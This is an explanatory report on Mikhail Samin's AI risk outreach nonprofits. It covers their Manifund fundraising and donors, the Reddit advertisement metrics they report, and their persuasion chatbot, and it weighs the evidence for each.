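# Mikhail Samin's AI Governance and Safety Institute and its Manifund fundraising

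## What are the Institute and the Fund, and what are they trying to do?

Mikhail Samin, a former political activist in Russia and the founder of a music-recognition company, runs two small nonprofits: the AI Governance and Safety Institute (AIGSI, hereafter the Institute) and the AI Safety and Governance Fund (AISGF, hereafter the Fund). Both try to persuade policymakers and the public that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, a danger known in the field as existential risk from AI. In August 2024 the Fund began asking for $50,000 on Manifund, a US charity whose website hosts public funding requests and shows how much each donor gave. It received $12,600 there. Nearly everything on record about the two nonprofits comes from Samin, their own websites or Manifund's public ledger.

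### Two bodies, one programme

The AI Safety and Governance Fund describes itself on its website as a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for organisations that promote social welfare. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and it may take some part in elections as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors generally can't deduct their gifts from taxable income. Most American charities are 501(c)(3)s, whose donors usually can. Those charities may lobby legislators only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates.

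Other AI safety groups have used this freedom. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a sister organization that formed in 2023 and lobbies for legislation on AI risk, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile in a database of American nonprofits. Public First Action is a far more political example. It is a 501(c)(4) that received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic and has ties to three super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Fund's published work is much less political. It consists of advertisements and a chatbot that explain the risk, which a 501(c)(3) could in principle have run too.

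The AI Governance and Safety Institute describes its mission as research, outreach and educating "stakeholders and the general public". It is not one of the government AI safety institutes. Its website doesn't state its legal form, and neither its website nor the Fund's gives a founding date.

There is also no public account of how the two divide the work. They raise money together on a joint page, *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, which presents a single programme. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Samin says the Institute runs advertisements that bring readers to an explanation of AI risk for $0.10 a click. The Manifund appeal, made in the Fund's name, lists the same price for what looks like the same work, so a donor could reasonably treat the two as one operation.

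AIGSI and AISGF say that nobody draws a salary, including the people who work full-time, and that all the money goes into communications: advertising, running the chatbot, and giving influential people copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the extinction risk. They say they also advise allied groups on strategy and communications, including the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book.

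### The argument for outreach

Samin thinks AI is 70 to 85% likely to kill everyone on the planet. That is high even among people who worry about this risk, many of whom would say a few percent. But his *In partial defence of p(doom)* (2026) treats such estimates as a shorthand that is useful for noticing that two people disagree, and not very useful once both know the basic arguments.

The AI Governance and Safety Institute argues that nobody designs or understands the algorithms inside modern AI systems. People write ordinary software as instructions for a machine to follow, whereas a modern AI system's algorithms are encoded in trillions of numbers set by a training process. According to the Institute, developers know how to use computing power to make a system better at achieving goals, but not how to control which goals it pursues, especially once it is as clever as they are. The Institute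 also argues that when two parties want different things, the more capable one tends to get its way even without hating the other, as humans usually do with monkeys.

Few researchers would dispute the description of training, but the claim about goals is contested. Developers do train their models towards the behaviour they want, with imperfect results. Samin's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that such methods will fail on a system smarter than its makers, badly enough to kill people.

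Samin turns to governments because, he writes in the appeal on Manifund, the AI companies are in a race and will not stop by themselves. He wants states to be able to make sure that nobody, anywhere in the world, builds superhuman AI before people know how to do it safely. No country could do this alone. He wants regulation to be narrow, with governments leaving alone, or even encouraging, uses that do not add to the risk, such as drug development. He also thinks officials could take some cheap measures before they fully share his view or accept a 70% chance of extinction, and that these measures would help them understand the problem and act on it later.

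It does require someone to explain the problem. According to AIGSI and AISGF, officials who understand the danger become allies who can press for treaties and laws, and a public that understands it makes it harder for the industry to interfere. The industry has money to do so. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports lighter regulation and is backed by technology executives and investors, held $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, Axios reported, after giving $20 million to affiliated groups.

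Samin's appeal for $50,000 can't match that spending. He instead proposes message testing, which means showing different wordings to different audiences and comparing the responses. A wording that helps a programmer understand the problem may not help a nurse, so the Fund would try many short explanations on many narrow groups, keep what works and share the results with other organisations. This is the most persuasive part of the plan, because a small budget could matter if much richer groups used the results to choose their messages.

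Some outside evidence suggests that brief explanations persuade people. In a small pilot, Noah Wilson had participants read about catastrophic risks from AI for about three minutes on average; 79% then reported more concern, and 80% more support for federal regulation. Participants reported these changes themselves, just after reading material meant to worry them, so the results are weak evidence of how long the concern lasts or whether anyone acts on it.

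AIGSI and AISGF are convinced that outreach is "literally the most effective way to spend money right now". The argument so far doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare outreach with alternatives such as technical research or direct lobbying. Samin's own ranking has not always matched the claim either. In a 2024 comment on rival groups, Samin wrote that MIRI should be the default choice for donations unless it said otherwise.

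The sharpest objection came from a reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Samin had announced the Fund's chatbot there in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025). The reader asked how the AI safety side could expect to win if persuasion becomes a contest between debating machines, given that its opponents "have many billions of dollars to burn". The objection also applies to persuasion without chatbots, because if testing messages works, anyone can do it, and groups with more money can run more tests.

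Samin's best answer is in *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, an essay he posted a month later. He concedes half of the objection, writing that the other side would win a contest of misleading arguments because it can put far more resources into making them. In his view, his side can win only where both sides get to present their arguments, and only because the truth supports it. He therefore values honesty as strategy as well as principle, and he tells his readers never to hedge, never to use an argument they do not believe, and to retract anything that turns out to be inexact.

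This reply is coherent, but it depends on audiences hearing both cases and on the truer case tending to win when they do, and Samin establishes neither. It also assumes that he is right about AI, which is what the audience is supposed to be deciding. He seems to see some of the difficulty himself. When a reader of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* asked for the chatbot's prompts, he refused, saying that others could put them to "low-integrity" uses.

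A failed campaign can do harm by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or making its advocates look like cranks, whereas failed research mostly wastes money. In the same 2024 comment, Samin said that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, risked polarising the issue, and that the protest group PauseAI was likely to do more harm than good. In his Manifund appeal, he promises that for his own work he will run polls, watch how people with different starting views respond, and avoid anything resembling a fake grassroots movement. He says he is withholding some details because they may be sensitive. These precautions are sensible, but a donor has to trust that he will notice when a message is backfiring.

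### The record he offered donors

Samin is best known for crowdfunding a Russian print edition of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction, which teaches scientific reasoning through Harry's adventures. The book has drawn many readers into effective altruism and AI safety. Samin opened the campaign in July 2018, asking for about 1.1 million roubles, and by the end of September 7,278 people had given 11.4 million, then about $175,000. He printed 21,000 copies instead of the planned 1,000. Each copy is a set of three volumes, so Samin also gives the total as 63,000 books.

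He tells donors that this became the most funded crowdfunding campaign in the history of Russia. It held that record for about a day, until a campaign for the board game *Gloomhaven* overtook it. That November, an independent magazine, *The New Times*, appealed for help with a fine of 22.3 million roubles and raised 25.4 million, more than twice Samin's total (Meduza, *Five reasons why Russians just donated 25.4 million rubles*, 2018).

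Samin writes in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* that about 11,000 copies went to the backers, and asks readers how best to use the rest. His main idea was to send them to winners of national and international olympiads in mathematics, computer science and other subjects. In an August 2024 update, he counted 1,400 copies sent to olympiad winners, more than 1,000 to public libraries and hundreds to computing students, with over 7,000 left. Elsewhere he puts the number sent to winners at 1,300, and explains that students have to fill out a form to get a book and that delivery inside Russia usually costs less than $5. His personal site, however, mentions "thousands of winners", so either the number has grown since or he is rounding up.

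The plan was for gifted students to read the book, pass it to friends, and then hear by email about effective altruism and AI safety. As anecdotal evidence that this works, Samin says that most Russian effective altruists came to the movement through the book. He also says that hundreds of thousands of people read it online. The campaign is good evidence that he can raise money from thousands of strangers and organise a large project, but weaker evidence that he can change what officials think about AI, since officials have different reasons to listen.

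The rest of the record is varied, and it rests almost entirely on his word:

- He coordinated Russian translations of a series by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and of videos about AI risk, which he says gathered millions of views.
- His company, AudD, let him give more than $100,000 to nonprofits, over $60,000 of it to MIRI.
- He co-founded the Moscow branch of the democratic movement Vesna, coordinated election observers in one district, helped the Anti-Corruption Foundation of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and helped the messaging service Telegram to get round censorship.
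- He won cases against the Russian state, one of them in the European Court of Human Rights.
- He changed the minds of three out of four people he talked to at an event for "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and explained the problem to people at think tanks and in the UK government.

The press covered the book campaign and Samin's year as head of the Russian Pastafarian Church, a parody religion that campaigns for the separation of church and state. An outsider could look up a court judgment. The only account of the conversations is Samin's own, and four people at one event is a very small sample. His political work aimed to turn Russia into a democracy by nonviolent means, and he acknowledges that "this goal wasn't achieved", though some local campaigns succeeded.

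At least one of the larger donors gave before Samin added the books and the activism to this list. In a copy of his Manifund appeal, *Testing and spreading messages to reduce AI x-risk*, from around the start of 2025, the track record section listed only the early advertising test and the accelerationist event.

### How the money moves

Anyone can give to a project on Manifund, and the project's page lists the donors beside their comments. Some of the money comes through regrantors, individuals to whom Manifund gives a budget, supplied by larger donors, to grant at their own discretion. Regrantors don't need a committee's approval, so each of these grants shows that one informed person liked the project. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's written reasons. It checks each grant before the recipient can withdraw the money and can veto it for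 any reason, though it says it will defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement.

Manifund is a 501(c)(3) and does not permit donations to political campaigns, so money the Fund raised there carried a restriction that the Fund's own legal form does not impose. Manifund also advises people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to apply to other funders. Samin made a public appeal but shared a longer-term strategy privately with one donor, so outsiders can see the donations but cannot check the whole plan against them.

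The other funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on existential risk. Its main evaluation, the S-process, runs twice a year. A panel of recommenders estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, software turns the estimates into proposed grants, and the funders make the final decision. Because this takes months, the SFF also offers speculation grants. The SFF's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes these as expedited grants decided outside the S-process by volunteers who each have a budget. Like a regrant, a speculation grant reflects one person's fairly quick judgement.

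Samin received a speculation grant and told Manifund's donors that the S-process was still considering his application. In a 2024 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he reported that he had received no money from the S-process. He said this should lead readers to rate the work somewhat lower and the value of an extra donation somewhat higher.

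## How much did the Manifund appeal raise, and who gave?

The appeal raised about a quarter of the $50,000 that Samin asked for, and one person probably gave four fifths of that. The AI Safety and Governance Fund's ledger on Manifund lists eleven payments into the project, totaling $12,600. The Fund withdrew all of it, taking $2,500 in the autumn of 2024, then $5,100 and $5,000 by the spring of 2025. Its Manifund account contains no other project, and the Institute does not appear to have run its own appeal.

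The ledger lists amounts but not names, most of which come from comments on the Manifund project page and from the donors' own accounts. Some of the money came through EA Community Choice, an August 2024 round in which Manifund gave people in effective altruism small sums to direct to projects. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time.

| Donor | Amount | Where the money came from |
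|---|---|---|
| Michael Dickens | $5,050 | $5,000 of his own; $50 apparently from EA Community Choice |
| Unnamed, probably Dickens | $5,000 | Fits his statement that he gave $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | $1,529 | Almost certainly his regranting budget |
| Mikhail Samin | $700 | Apparently his EA Community Choice allocation |
| EA Community Choice | $96 | Matching money |
| Lucie Philippon | $50 | Unknown |
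| Unnamed | $175 | Four gifts of $100, $30, $25 and $20 |
| **Total** | **$12,600** | |

### The donors

Manifund credited Michael Dickens, a researcher who publishes long explanations of his donations, with $5,050 in early 2025. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, however, Dickens (2025) reports a $10,000 donation to the Fund, which would account for the second gift of $5,000, whose donor is unnamed.

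The match isn't perfect, because a copy of Dickens's Manifund account from about April 2025 lists only one $5,000 gift to the project. He had deposited $10,000 shortly before that gift, so he had another $5,000 to give. He could also have sent the other half directly to the Fund, in which case an unknown donor gave the second $5,000 on Manifund. But most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, which he can't use to support political groups. This gave him a good reason to give through Manifund, a 501(c)(3), both times. The Manifund route probably also explains why he lists the Fund among his tax-deductible options, even though the Fund is a 501(c)(4).

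Ryan Kidd gave $1,529. He runs MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, and is one of Manifund's regrantors. The seven smaller payments in the same batch come to $971, so his donation brought the total to exactly $2,500. Projects on Manifund can have a minimum, so $2,500 was probably the Fund's, and Kidd probably gave the amount still needed to reach it. In Krueger's *Evitable*, an appeal for another nonprofit that warns the public about AI, donors only pledge their money, and they get it back if the project misses its minimum or Manifund doesn't approve it. The Fund's other donors might likewise have got their money back without Kidd's donation.

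Kidd almost certainly paid the $1,529 from his regranting budget, because he seems to have spent his personal allocation on something else. His account received $600, which looks like that allocation, around the time of EA Community Choice, and he gave exactly $600 to a series of videos about AI alignment. He has since backed many other attempts to explain AI risk to the public, including a documentary ($5,000) and a musical ($6,500). His account shows no second gift to the Fund, and he left no comment on the project page explaining the first. The gift is a mild endorsement, since it was a small top-up and Kidd has made dozens of grants.

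Lucie Philippon, who gave $50, did leave a comment expressing trust in Samin's views on AI safety. Philippon wrote that Samin had changed Philippon's mind on many topics, often quickly. This is a recommendation of Samin as a persuader, though it comes from a friendly source.

Very little of the first $2,500 was donors' own money. Kidd's grant, Samin's allocation, the matching money and Dickens's first $50 make up $2,375 of it. Dickens's $50 seems to have been the last of his allocation. His account received $701 in August 2024, and he had already sent $200 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $451 to volunteers of the protest group PauseAI.

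### A match of $96

An anonymous donor put up $200,000 for EA Community Choice. Each participant could direct between $100 and $800, with larger amounts for people who had contributed to effective altruism in more ways. Manifund set aside $100,000 of the total to match their choices. Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) describes the aim as "more democratic than technocratic", because a few large funders make most funding decisions in effective altruism and Manifund suspected that they miss what ordinary members know. Donations opened on 21 August and closed on 3 September.

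Manifund used quadratic matching, which rewards many separate donors more than one large donor. Under the standard rule, one takes the square root of each gift, adds up the roots, squares the sum and subtracts the gifts themselves. The remainder is the match:

match = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)² − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

A single gift of $700 earns no match, because squaring its square root gives back the same $700. Seven gifts of $100 have square roots of 10 each, which add up to 70. Squaring 70 gives 4,900, and subtracting the $700 in gifts leaves a match of $4,200. If Samin gives $700 and Philippon gives just $50, the match is $374.

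Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page states the rule slightly differently, making the match proportional to the square of the sum of the gifts' square roots. It doesn't mention subtracting anything. Taken literally, this formula would give a lone $700 gift one-seventh of the match that seven $100 gifts would get. The pool was fixed, so projects had to share $100,000 however high their scores were.

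The ledger of Manifund's *EA Community Choice* account shows a matching payment of $96 to the Fund, so one of the seven small payments that preceded Kidd's was a match rather than a donor's gift. Only five of the 54 projects that received matching money received less. Lightcone received $24,628. Among projects closer to the Fund's line of work, PauseAI's volunteers received $703, the alignment videos $331, and Doom Debates, a show about extinction risk, $308.

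Few people chose the Fund. This is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because Manifund suggested that participants reward projects for the value they had already got from them. The Fund had barely started and had a plan but no results, so it was likely to do badly under that advice.

### Samin's gift to his own project

Sasha Cooper, who also had a project in the round, objected to Samin's $700 in the comments. Cooper compared it to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do. Cooper wrote that most participants with their own projects had resisted funding themselves at all, "let alone the full amount". If people kept their allocations, Cooper argued, the round would hand out money on a first-come, first-served basis, and its funder would learn almost nothing about which projects the community valued.

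Samin replied that he knew of no better use for the money, because at ten cents a click, $700 would bring seven thousand people to a website explaining the risk. He said he runs his projects because he thinks they matter most, and had put more than $30,000 of his own money into them. He didn't see why giving to something less effective would make his choice more informative. He added that quadratic matching gives little to someone who funds himself alone, and thought it would have been worse if people from five organisations had agreed to fund one another, because they would have collected a lot of matching money while revealing very little.

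Cooper was not persuaded and wrote that Samin could have increased the total funding pool and revealed something about several other projects by splitting the money, whereas anyone could have guessed that he favoured his own. Cooper then asked how many of the other proposals Samin had read. Samin said he had looked at all the projects in the AI governance category, though he didn't think he had opened every one, and that he was sceptical of most of what people were doing.

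Austin Chen of Manifund pointed out that the round's FAQ explicitly allowed people to fund projects they worked on, and that they were asked only to say so in a comment. He added that Manifund had wanted to include people without much time to evaluate strangers' projects, and that he wouldn't call the gift a defection. Cooper still thought the gift was antisocial. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, Cooper (2024) makes the same criticism of the round in general, reporting that most people gave themselves nothing and the few exceptions gave themselves everything.

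Cooper's argument about the funding pool fails because the matching money was fixed at $100,000, so splitting a gift could only move matching money from one project to another. The argument about information is right, because an outside donor learns nothing new from a founder's gift to his own project. Samin gave $700 of the $971 that the project had before Kidd's grant.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the thread that the page seemed to cap donations at $500, which Samin's own gift had already exceeded. Samin hadn't meant to set a cap and asked Manifund to fix it.

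### Why Dickens ranked the Fund first

Dickens's donation is better evidence because he had compared the Fund with alternatives and written down his reasons. In November 2024 he reviewed 28 organisations, most of them working on AI policy, and ranked the Fund first, ahead of PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and MIRI. He had already concluded, with 80% confidence, that policy work was more promising than technical research, which he did not expect to make AI safe in time.

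He explained the choice in a comment on Manifund, writing that campaigners for regulation had little data on which messages work and that the Fund could collect some without much money. If it succeeded, every later campaign could use the findings.

Dickens ranked the 28 organisations by where his next few thousand dollars would do the most good, so groups that already had plenty of money ranked lower whatever their merits. The Fund's first place therefore didn't mean he thought it was the best organisation, and he expected it to fall quickly if it raised more. He planned to give it only $5,000, compared with $30,000 for PauseAI US, because he didn't want to supply too large a share of a small organisation's budget. If the second $5,000 on Manifund is his, he supplied about 80% of what the appeal raised.

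He said he had spent one or two hours on each organisation, was not qualified to evaluate AI policy groups, and could be substantially wrong in many cases. He credited Samin with a good record on AI safety projects "from what I can see". He also relied on the plans that Samin had shown him privately and asked him not to publish.

Dickens also counted it in the Fund's favour that it had received a speculation grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose grants he generally likes. He said he did not mind if his money replaced money that the SFF would otherwise have given. The largest donation on Manifund was based partly on one person's fairly quick judgement at the SFF, so the two endorsements are less independent than they look.

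In a comment on the ranking, Samin urged Dickens to give to PauseAI Global, the international organisation, instead of PauseAI US, but Dickens still donated mainly to PauseAI US that year.

By November 2025 he had decided to give the Fund nothing more that year. He wrote that he had liked the original project because he expected a lot of message testing for not much money. He was less certain about the chatbot, the Fund's new project, and about how well message testing could scale. He remained optimistic, but not enough to keep the Fund among his top candidates. His favourite approaches to extinction risk were now talking to policymakers and writing legislation. In explaining his decision, he didn't mention any results from the tests he had paid for.

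### Money from elsewhere

In an update from around early 2025, the Fund said it had raised about $23,000 in total. If that figure includes everything from Manifund, roughly $10,400 came from other sources. The only one Samin named in the appeal was the SFF's speculation grant, so the grant was probably worth about $10,000, although he did not give the amount there. The Fund also said $23,000 was less than half the minimum it needed to get the information it wanted, so the minimum was above $46,000, close to the original goal.

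In the same comment on Dickens's ranking, Samin wrote that he was waiting for feedback from the SFF before actively raising money elsewhere, which partly explains why the list of donors is short.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process did not supply the missing money. Its published list of recommended grants includes neither Samin's Institute nor his Fund in any round from 2024 to 2026. The list omits speculation grants and unsuccessful applicants, so it doesn't show whether Samin applied again.

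The SFF was willing to fund work on AI policy and extinction risk. In its 2024 round, it recommended $586,000 for Palisade Research, $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy and $54,000 for MIRI, three of the four groups that Dickens had ranked just below the Fund. In 2026, it recommended almost $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, part of a movement that Samin had advised donors to avoid.

Around the start of 2026, the Manifund appeal still said that the SFF was evaluating the Fund's application. Unless Samin had applied again, this was long out of date and could have led new donors to think a large grant might still be coming.

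## What did the money pay for, and what did the advertisements show?

The $12,600 probably went on advertisements, the running costs of a chatbot and copies of a book, but the AI Safety and Governance Fund has not published how much it spent on each. In the Manifund appeal, the spending plan depended on the size of the annual budget, and most of the work described was advertising. In its early 2025 update, the Fund said it hadn't really started to spend much of the roughly $23,000 it had raised from all sources, because the sum was too small to get the information it wanted. It had moved all the Manifund money to its own bank account by that spring, but this doesn't show that it had spent the money.

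The best-known result, a price of $0.10 a click, came before nearly all of the donations. Samin was already quoting it in the summer of 2024, when he defended his $700 gift to his own project. So the donors didn't pay for that result, though they may have paid for later tests that repeated it.

By October 2025, the work had shifted to a chatbot, and the advertisements now send people to it. Samin explained under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* that he had started by testing many posts on narrow audiences, which went pretty well, and then decided that a chatbot could be more personal and collect better data. The chatbot costs money each time someone uses it, and it has about 290,000 tokens (fragments of words) of AI safety material for the underlying model to draw on. It stopped working at one point because Samin had run out of credit with the model's supplier. The original plan allowed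 for new forms of messaging, so the chatbot was a legitimate use of the money, but it was not the use that had attracted the largest known donor.

The rest goes on copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AIGSI and AISGF say these are for influential people, and AISGF also offers a free copy to website visitors who ask. Neither gives the number of copies. Both nonprofits say they pay no salaries, which would leave more for advertising, but outsiders can't check this because neither appears to have published accounts.

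The lack of tax records may have an innocent explanation. American nonprofits that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can file Form 990-N, a short electronic notice with no breakdown of spending, and the Fund's known income was well under that limit. The news organisation ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns leaves out groups that file only this notice, according to its entry for an unrelated charity, *Ai For Good Foundation*.

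### Testing messages on Reddit

The Fund wants to find wordings that make people understand the technical problem, or that worry them "for valid reasons". Its advertisements draw on the same argument about training, goals and monkeys that appears on the AI Governance and Safety Institute's website.

Dickens asked on Manifund how Samin would find people and tell which messages worked. Samin said he would target advertisements at narrow audiences, then look at engagement and at what people did on a website afterwards. He thought this would be much cheaper and faster than focus groups or Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. He also planned surveys but didn't expect to learn much from them, because people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them.

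Samin tests messages on narrow audiences, though he would eventually like to reach everyone. He argues that anyone who wants to make a good Super Bowl commercial should first learn what works on each kind of person, since an average response doesn't show whom a message failed or why. He compares relying on that average to training a neural network while seeing only its average error over a huge batch of examples, which would show whether a change had helped but give little idea of what to change next.

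This is a good argument, but Reddit only partly suits it. The Fund can choose people there by location, interests and subreddit (a forum on one topic), but can't directly select by age or gender. It preferred Reddit to Twitter because it had tested Twitter with nonsensical advertisements and found it far noisier. That was a sensible check, since a meaningless advertisement should attract little real interest, but the Fund has not published the numbers.

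Reddit also lets people downvote advertisements, so the Fund can see dislike as well as interest. The Fund leaves comments open, against Reddit's advice, to find out what people think.

### The figures

| Measure | What it counts | Early 2025 | Later websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | Share of views that end in a click | 3–5%, up to 15% for some audiences | About 5%, up to 11% |
| Upvote ratio | Share of votes that are upvotes | About 75% | 75% |
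| Share rate | Share of people clicking who then press the share button | 5–6% | 5–6% |
| Cost per click | Advertising cost divided by clicks | About $0.10 | As low as $0.10, "always under $0.50" |

All these figures come from the Fund and the Institute. AIGSI and AISGF put Reddit's benchmark for click-through rates at 0.2 to 0.6% and describe their own results as more than ten times better. Whether that is right depends on which end of the benchmark is used. A rate of 5% is 25 times the bottom but only about eight times the top, and 3% is five times the top. Even five times the top is very good. The benchmark looks plausible, since Weinberg's *On reddit, roughly 500 views = 1 click* reports about one click per 500 views, or 0.2%, on ordinary unpaid posts.

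But the clicks may not be comparable. Weinberg counted people who left Reddit for a newsletter. The Fund's best results are for long posts that people can read on Reddit itself. Its share rate covers people who "click on an advertised post", so many of its clicks may only have opened the post, which is a smaller step than leaving for an unfamiliar website. Samin nevertheless gives the same $0.10 as the price of a click to a website explaining the risk. If the benchmark comes mostly from advertisements that link elsewhere, some of the Fund's advantage comes from the format of its advertisements rather than their message.

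The highest reported click-through rate also fell, from 15% in the early update to 11% on the later websites. Adding results can't lower a maximum, so the later figure must cover a different set of advertisements or correct the earlier one. The Fund hasn't explained which. Its home page attributes the 5% to its best advertisements, shown to the general public with no targeting, whereas the early update described 3 to 5% as consistent.

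The low price per click mostly follows from the high click-through rate, so the two shouldn't count as separate successes. At a click-through rate of 5% and $0.10 a click, a thousand views cost $5. If views cost the same but the click-through rate matched Reddit's benchmark, each click would cost between about $0.83 and $2.50.

If the Fund had spent all $12,600 on advertising, it could have bought 126,000 clicks at $0.10 each or 25,200 at $0.50. This is only an illustration, since some of the money went elsewhere and one person can click more than once. These prices also exclude the unpaid work of writing and testing the advertisements. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, a comparison of people who make videos about AI risk, asked some unpaid creators to include the value of their time. It also adjusted its results for the quality of the audience and how faithfully the videos conveyed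 the message. The Fund's figures are not adjusted for either, so every click counts equally, regardless of who made it.

The upvotes are the most impressive result. According to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, almost all normal advertisements on Reddit get more downvotes than upvotes. It estimates the usual upvote ratio at 5 to 30%, based on less polished advertisements of its own. It said it had never seen another group's advertisement about extinction risk get more upvotes than downvotes, and asked readers to tell it of any that did.

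Still, an upvote may come from someone who already agreed. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens cites a poll in which 56% of American voters said it would be good to slow AI progress significantly and 27% disagreed, so about two thirds of those who took a side favored a slowdown. Reddit users aren't a sample of voters, and slowing AI is a milder idea than AI causing human extinction, but an advertisement that changed nobody's mind could plausibly get an upvote ratio not far below 75%.

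The Fund was most surprised by the share rate, which it called "insanely high". At a click-through rate of 5%, that is about three presses of the share button per thousand views. Some people may have shared the post with a friend to make fun of it.

### From clicks to beliefs

The Fund hasn't published the number of views, clicks or votes used to calculate any of these percentages. This matters most for the highest ones, because someone who tests many small audiences will find a few that look excellent by luck. If 15 out of 100 people clicked, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 23%. If 1,500 out of 10,000 clicked, it would be close to 15%.

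By the usual statistical standards, telling a click-through rate of 3% from one of 4% takes about 5,300 views of each advertisement. At $5 per thousand views, comparing two wordings this way would cost about $53, so $12,600 would pay for more than 200 comparisons. Dickens was therefore right that a small budget could buy a lot of message testing, provided that clicks are the right measure.

Clicks are a poor measure of belief, and they are also a flawed measure of interest. Samin told Dickens that social media algorithms might add noise because they don't show advertisements to random samples of people. The likely result is bias, which is worse. If a platform shows each advertisement to the people it expects to respond, two wordings can reach different kinds of people, and one may get more clicks simply because its audience was more receptive. Spending more money to reach a bigger sample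 wouldn't correct this bias, and would make the Fund more confident in the wrong answer.

Samin has set a higher standard than clicks. In a comment on someone else's research, he wrote that concern about AI can be a good proxy if people have understood something true, but is not a good target otherwise. Clicks are a weaker proxy than concern, because people also click out of curiosity, alarm or irritation. Weinberg found that only about one in a hundred people who clicked became email subscribers.

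The Fund accepted much of this in early 2025. It said it did not know the long-term outcomes, including how far people changed their minds, and would need a bigger budget to measure them robustly. It had some evidence from comments but didn't know what happened to most people. The later joint website says more confidently that "judging by comments, we're convincing people". But people who comment on an advertisement are a small and unusual minority, and the Fund has published no follow-up of the rest.

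A reader of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* suggested a better test, which he and his colleagues had already used on opinion articles and videos. They asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, showed them the material, and asked again. They counted anyone who added AI to the list or moved it up as converted. The reader recalled typical conversion rates of 30 to 65%, and said that a study of 300 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific was not horribly expensive.

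Such a survey isn't perfect either, since people who have just read about AI can guess what answer the researcher wants. A comparison group that read something else would help, as would asking again a month later. But the survey would measure belief, and the researcher could randomly assign who sees which message. Samin called the question a great idea and said he would look into Prolific. His LessWrong posts from then until the end of June 2026 include a tracker of AI super PACs and a long criticism of Anthropic's governance, but no results from such a survey and no new report on the advertisements.

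The Fund also hasn't published its findings about which messages work on whom, which were supposed to make a small project valuable. In early 2025 it said that it saw many interesting differences between audiences but didn't know the underlying cause of many of them. Samin may have shared more in private. The public results show that the Fund can write advertisements that people on Reddit click and like, which is useful to know, but another campaign couldn't use them to choose between two messages.

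### Policymakers and allied groups

Even less of the work with officials can be checked. Samin says he has explained the problem to people at think tanks and in the UK government. He added this to the appeal after the start of 2025, when most of the donors had already given, so the conversations probably took place after those donations, though he may have had them earlier and not mentioned them. Elsewhere he mentions talking to MPs' staff, and in *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* he says he has "terrified diplomats" while "dressed very nerdy". He doesn't name any of these people or say what they did afterwards. Officials often have good reasons to keep such meetings private, but without these details outsiders can't confirm the meetings or tell whether they mattered.

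AIGSI and AISGF say they help the Center for AI Safety and MIRI with strategy and communications, but give no examples. Samin has donated to both, including $1,000 to the Center for AI Safety in 2024, so he plausibly knows people there, but the donations don't show that either group takes his advice.

He gives a more specific example from PauseAI, a group he otherwise criticises. According to Samin, the group once claimed on its website that malicious people armed with AI would probably break into every system, take the internet offline and bring society down. He thought this would make anyone who knew about cybersecurity dismiss the rest of its case. He says he talked to the leaders of PauseAI Global and they edited the claims. Old copies of the website could show whether the text changed, but not who persuaded them to change it. In a public exchange, he also told a member of AI Safety Info,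 which has its own chatbot about AI risk, that he had shared the details of his chatbot's setup with the team. The member didn't dispute this.

Governments have begun to pay more attention to extinction risk, but Samin doesn't credit his advertisements. In *Today might be my last birthday* (April 2026), he writes that dozens of congressional offices have talked about the issue. He attributes the change to a public statement by leading scientists, prominent endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warnings from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and evidence-based explanations of the problem. The Fund's work could be among those explanations, but he doesn't say it is.

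## Does the chatbot change people's minds?

The chatbot probably changes some people's minds, but nobody knows how many. The Fund's evidence is a small set of ratings on a scale that combines whether a reply was helpful with whether it changed the reader's mind. Experiments with other chatbots provide better evidence, and those chatbots shifted people's beliefs substantially.

Samin announced the chatbot on 3 October 2025, and he titled one copy of the announcement *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (2025). He built the chatbot to copy how he talks in person to strangers about AI, from Uber drivers to MPs' staff. He works out from their questions what information they are missing, then explains it in a way they will find intuitive. A fixed advertisement can't do this because it gives everyone the same explanation.

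Visitors to the chatbot enter their age and profession, then type a question or a reason they don't expect AI to kill everyone, or pick one from a list of common ones. The chatbot then responds to it. Samin says the personal details help the model tailor its explanation to the reader and let the Fund see which arguments work on whom. Some people dislike giving these details.

Samin shaped the chatbot's behaviour mainly through its background text of 290,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. AI Safety Info's chatbot instead searches a library of human-written answers for relevant passages. Samin thinks that method is better for linking to sources but works badly for unusual questions. A member of the AI Safety Info team replied, however, that their bot had improved a lot at answering them.

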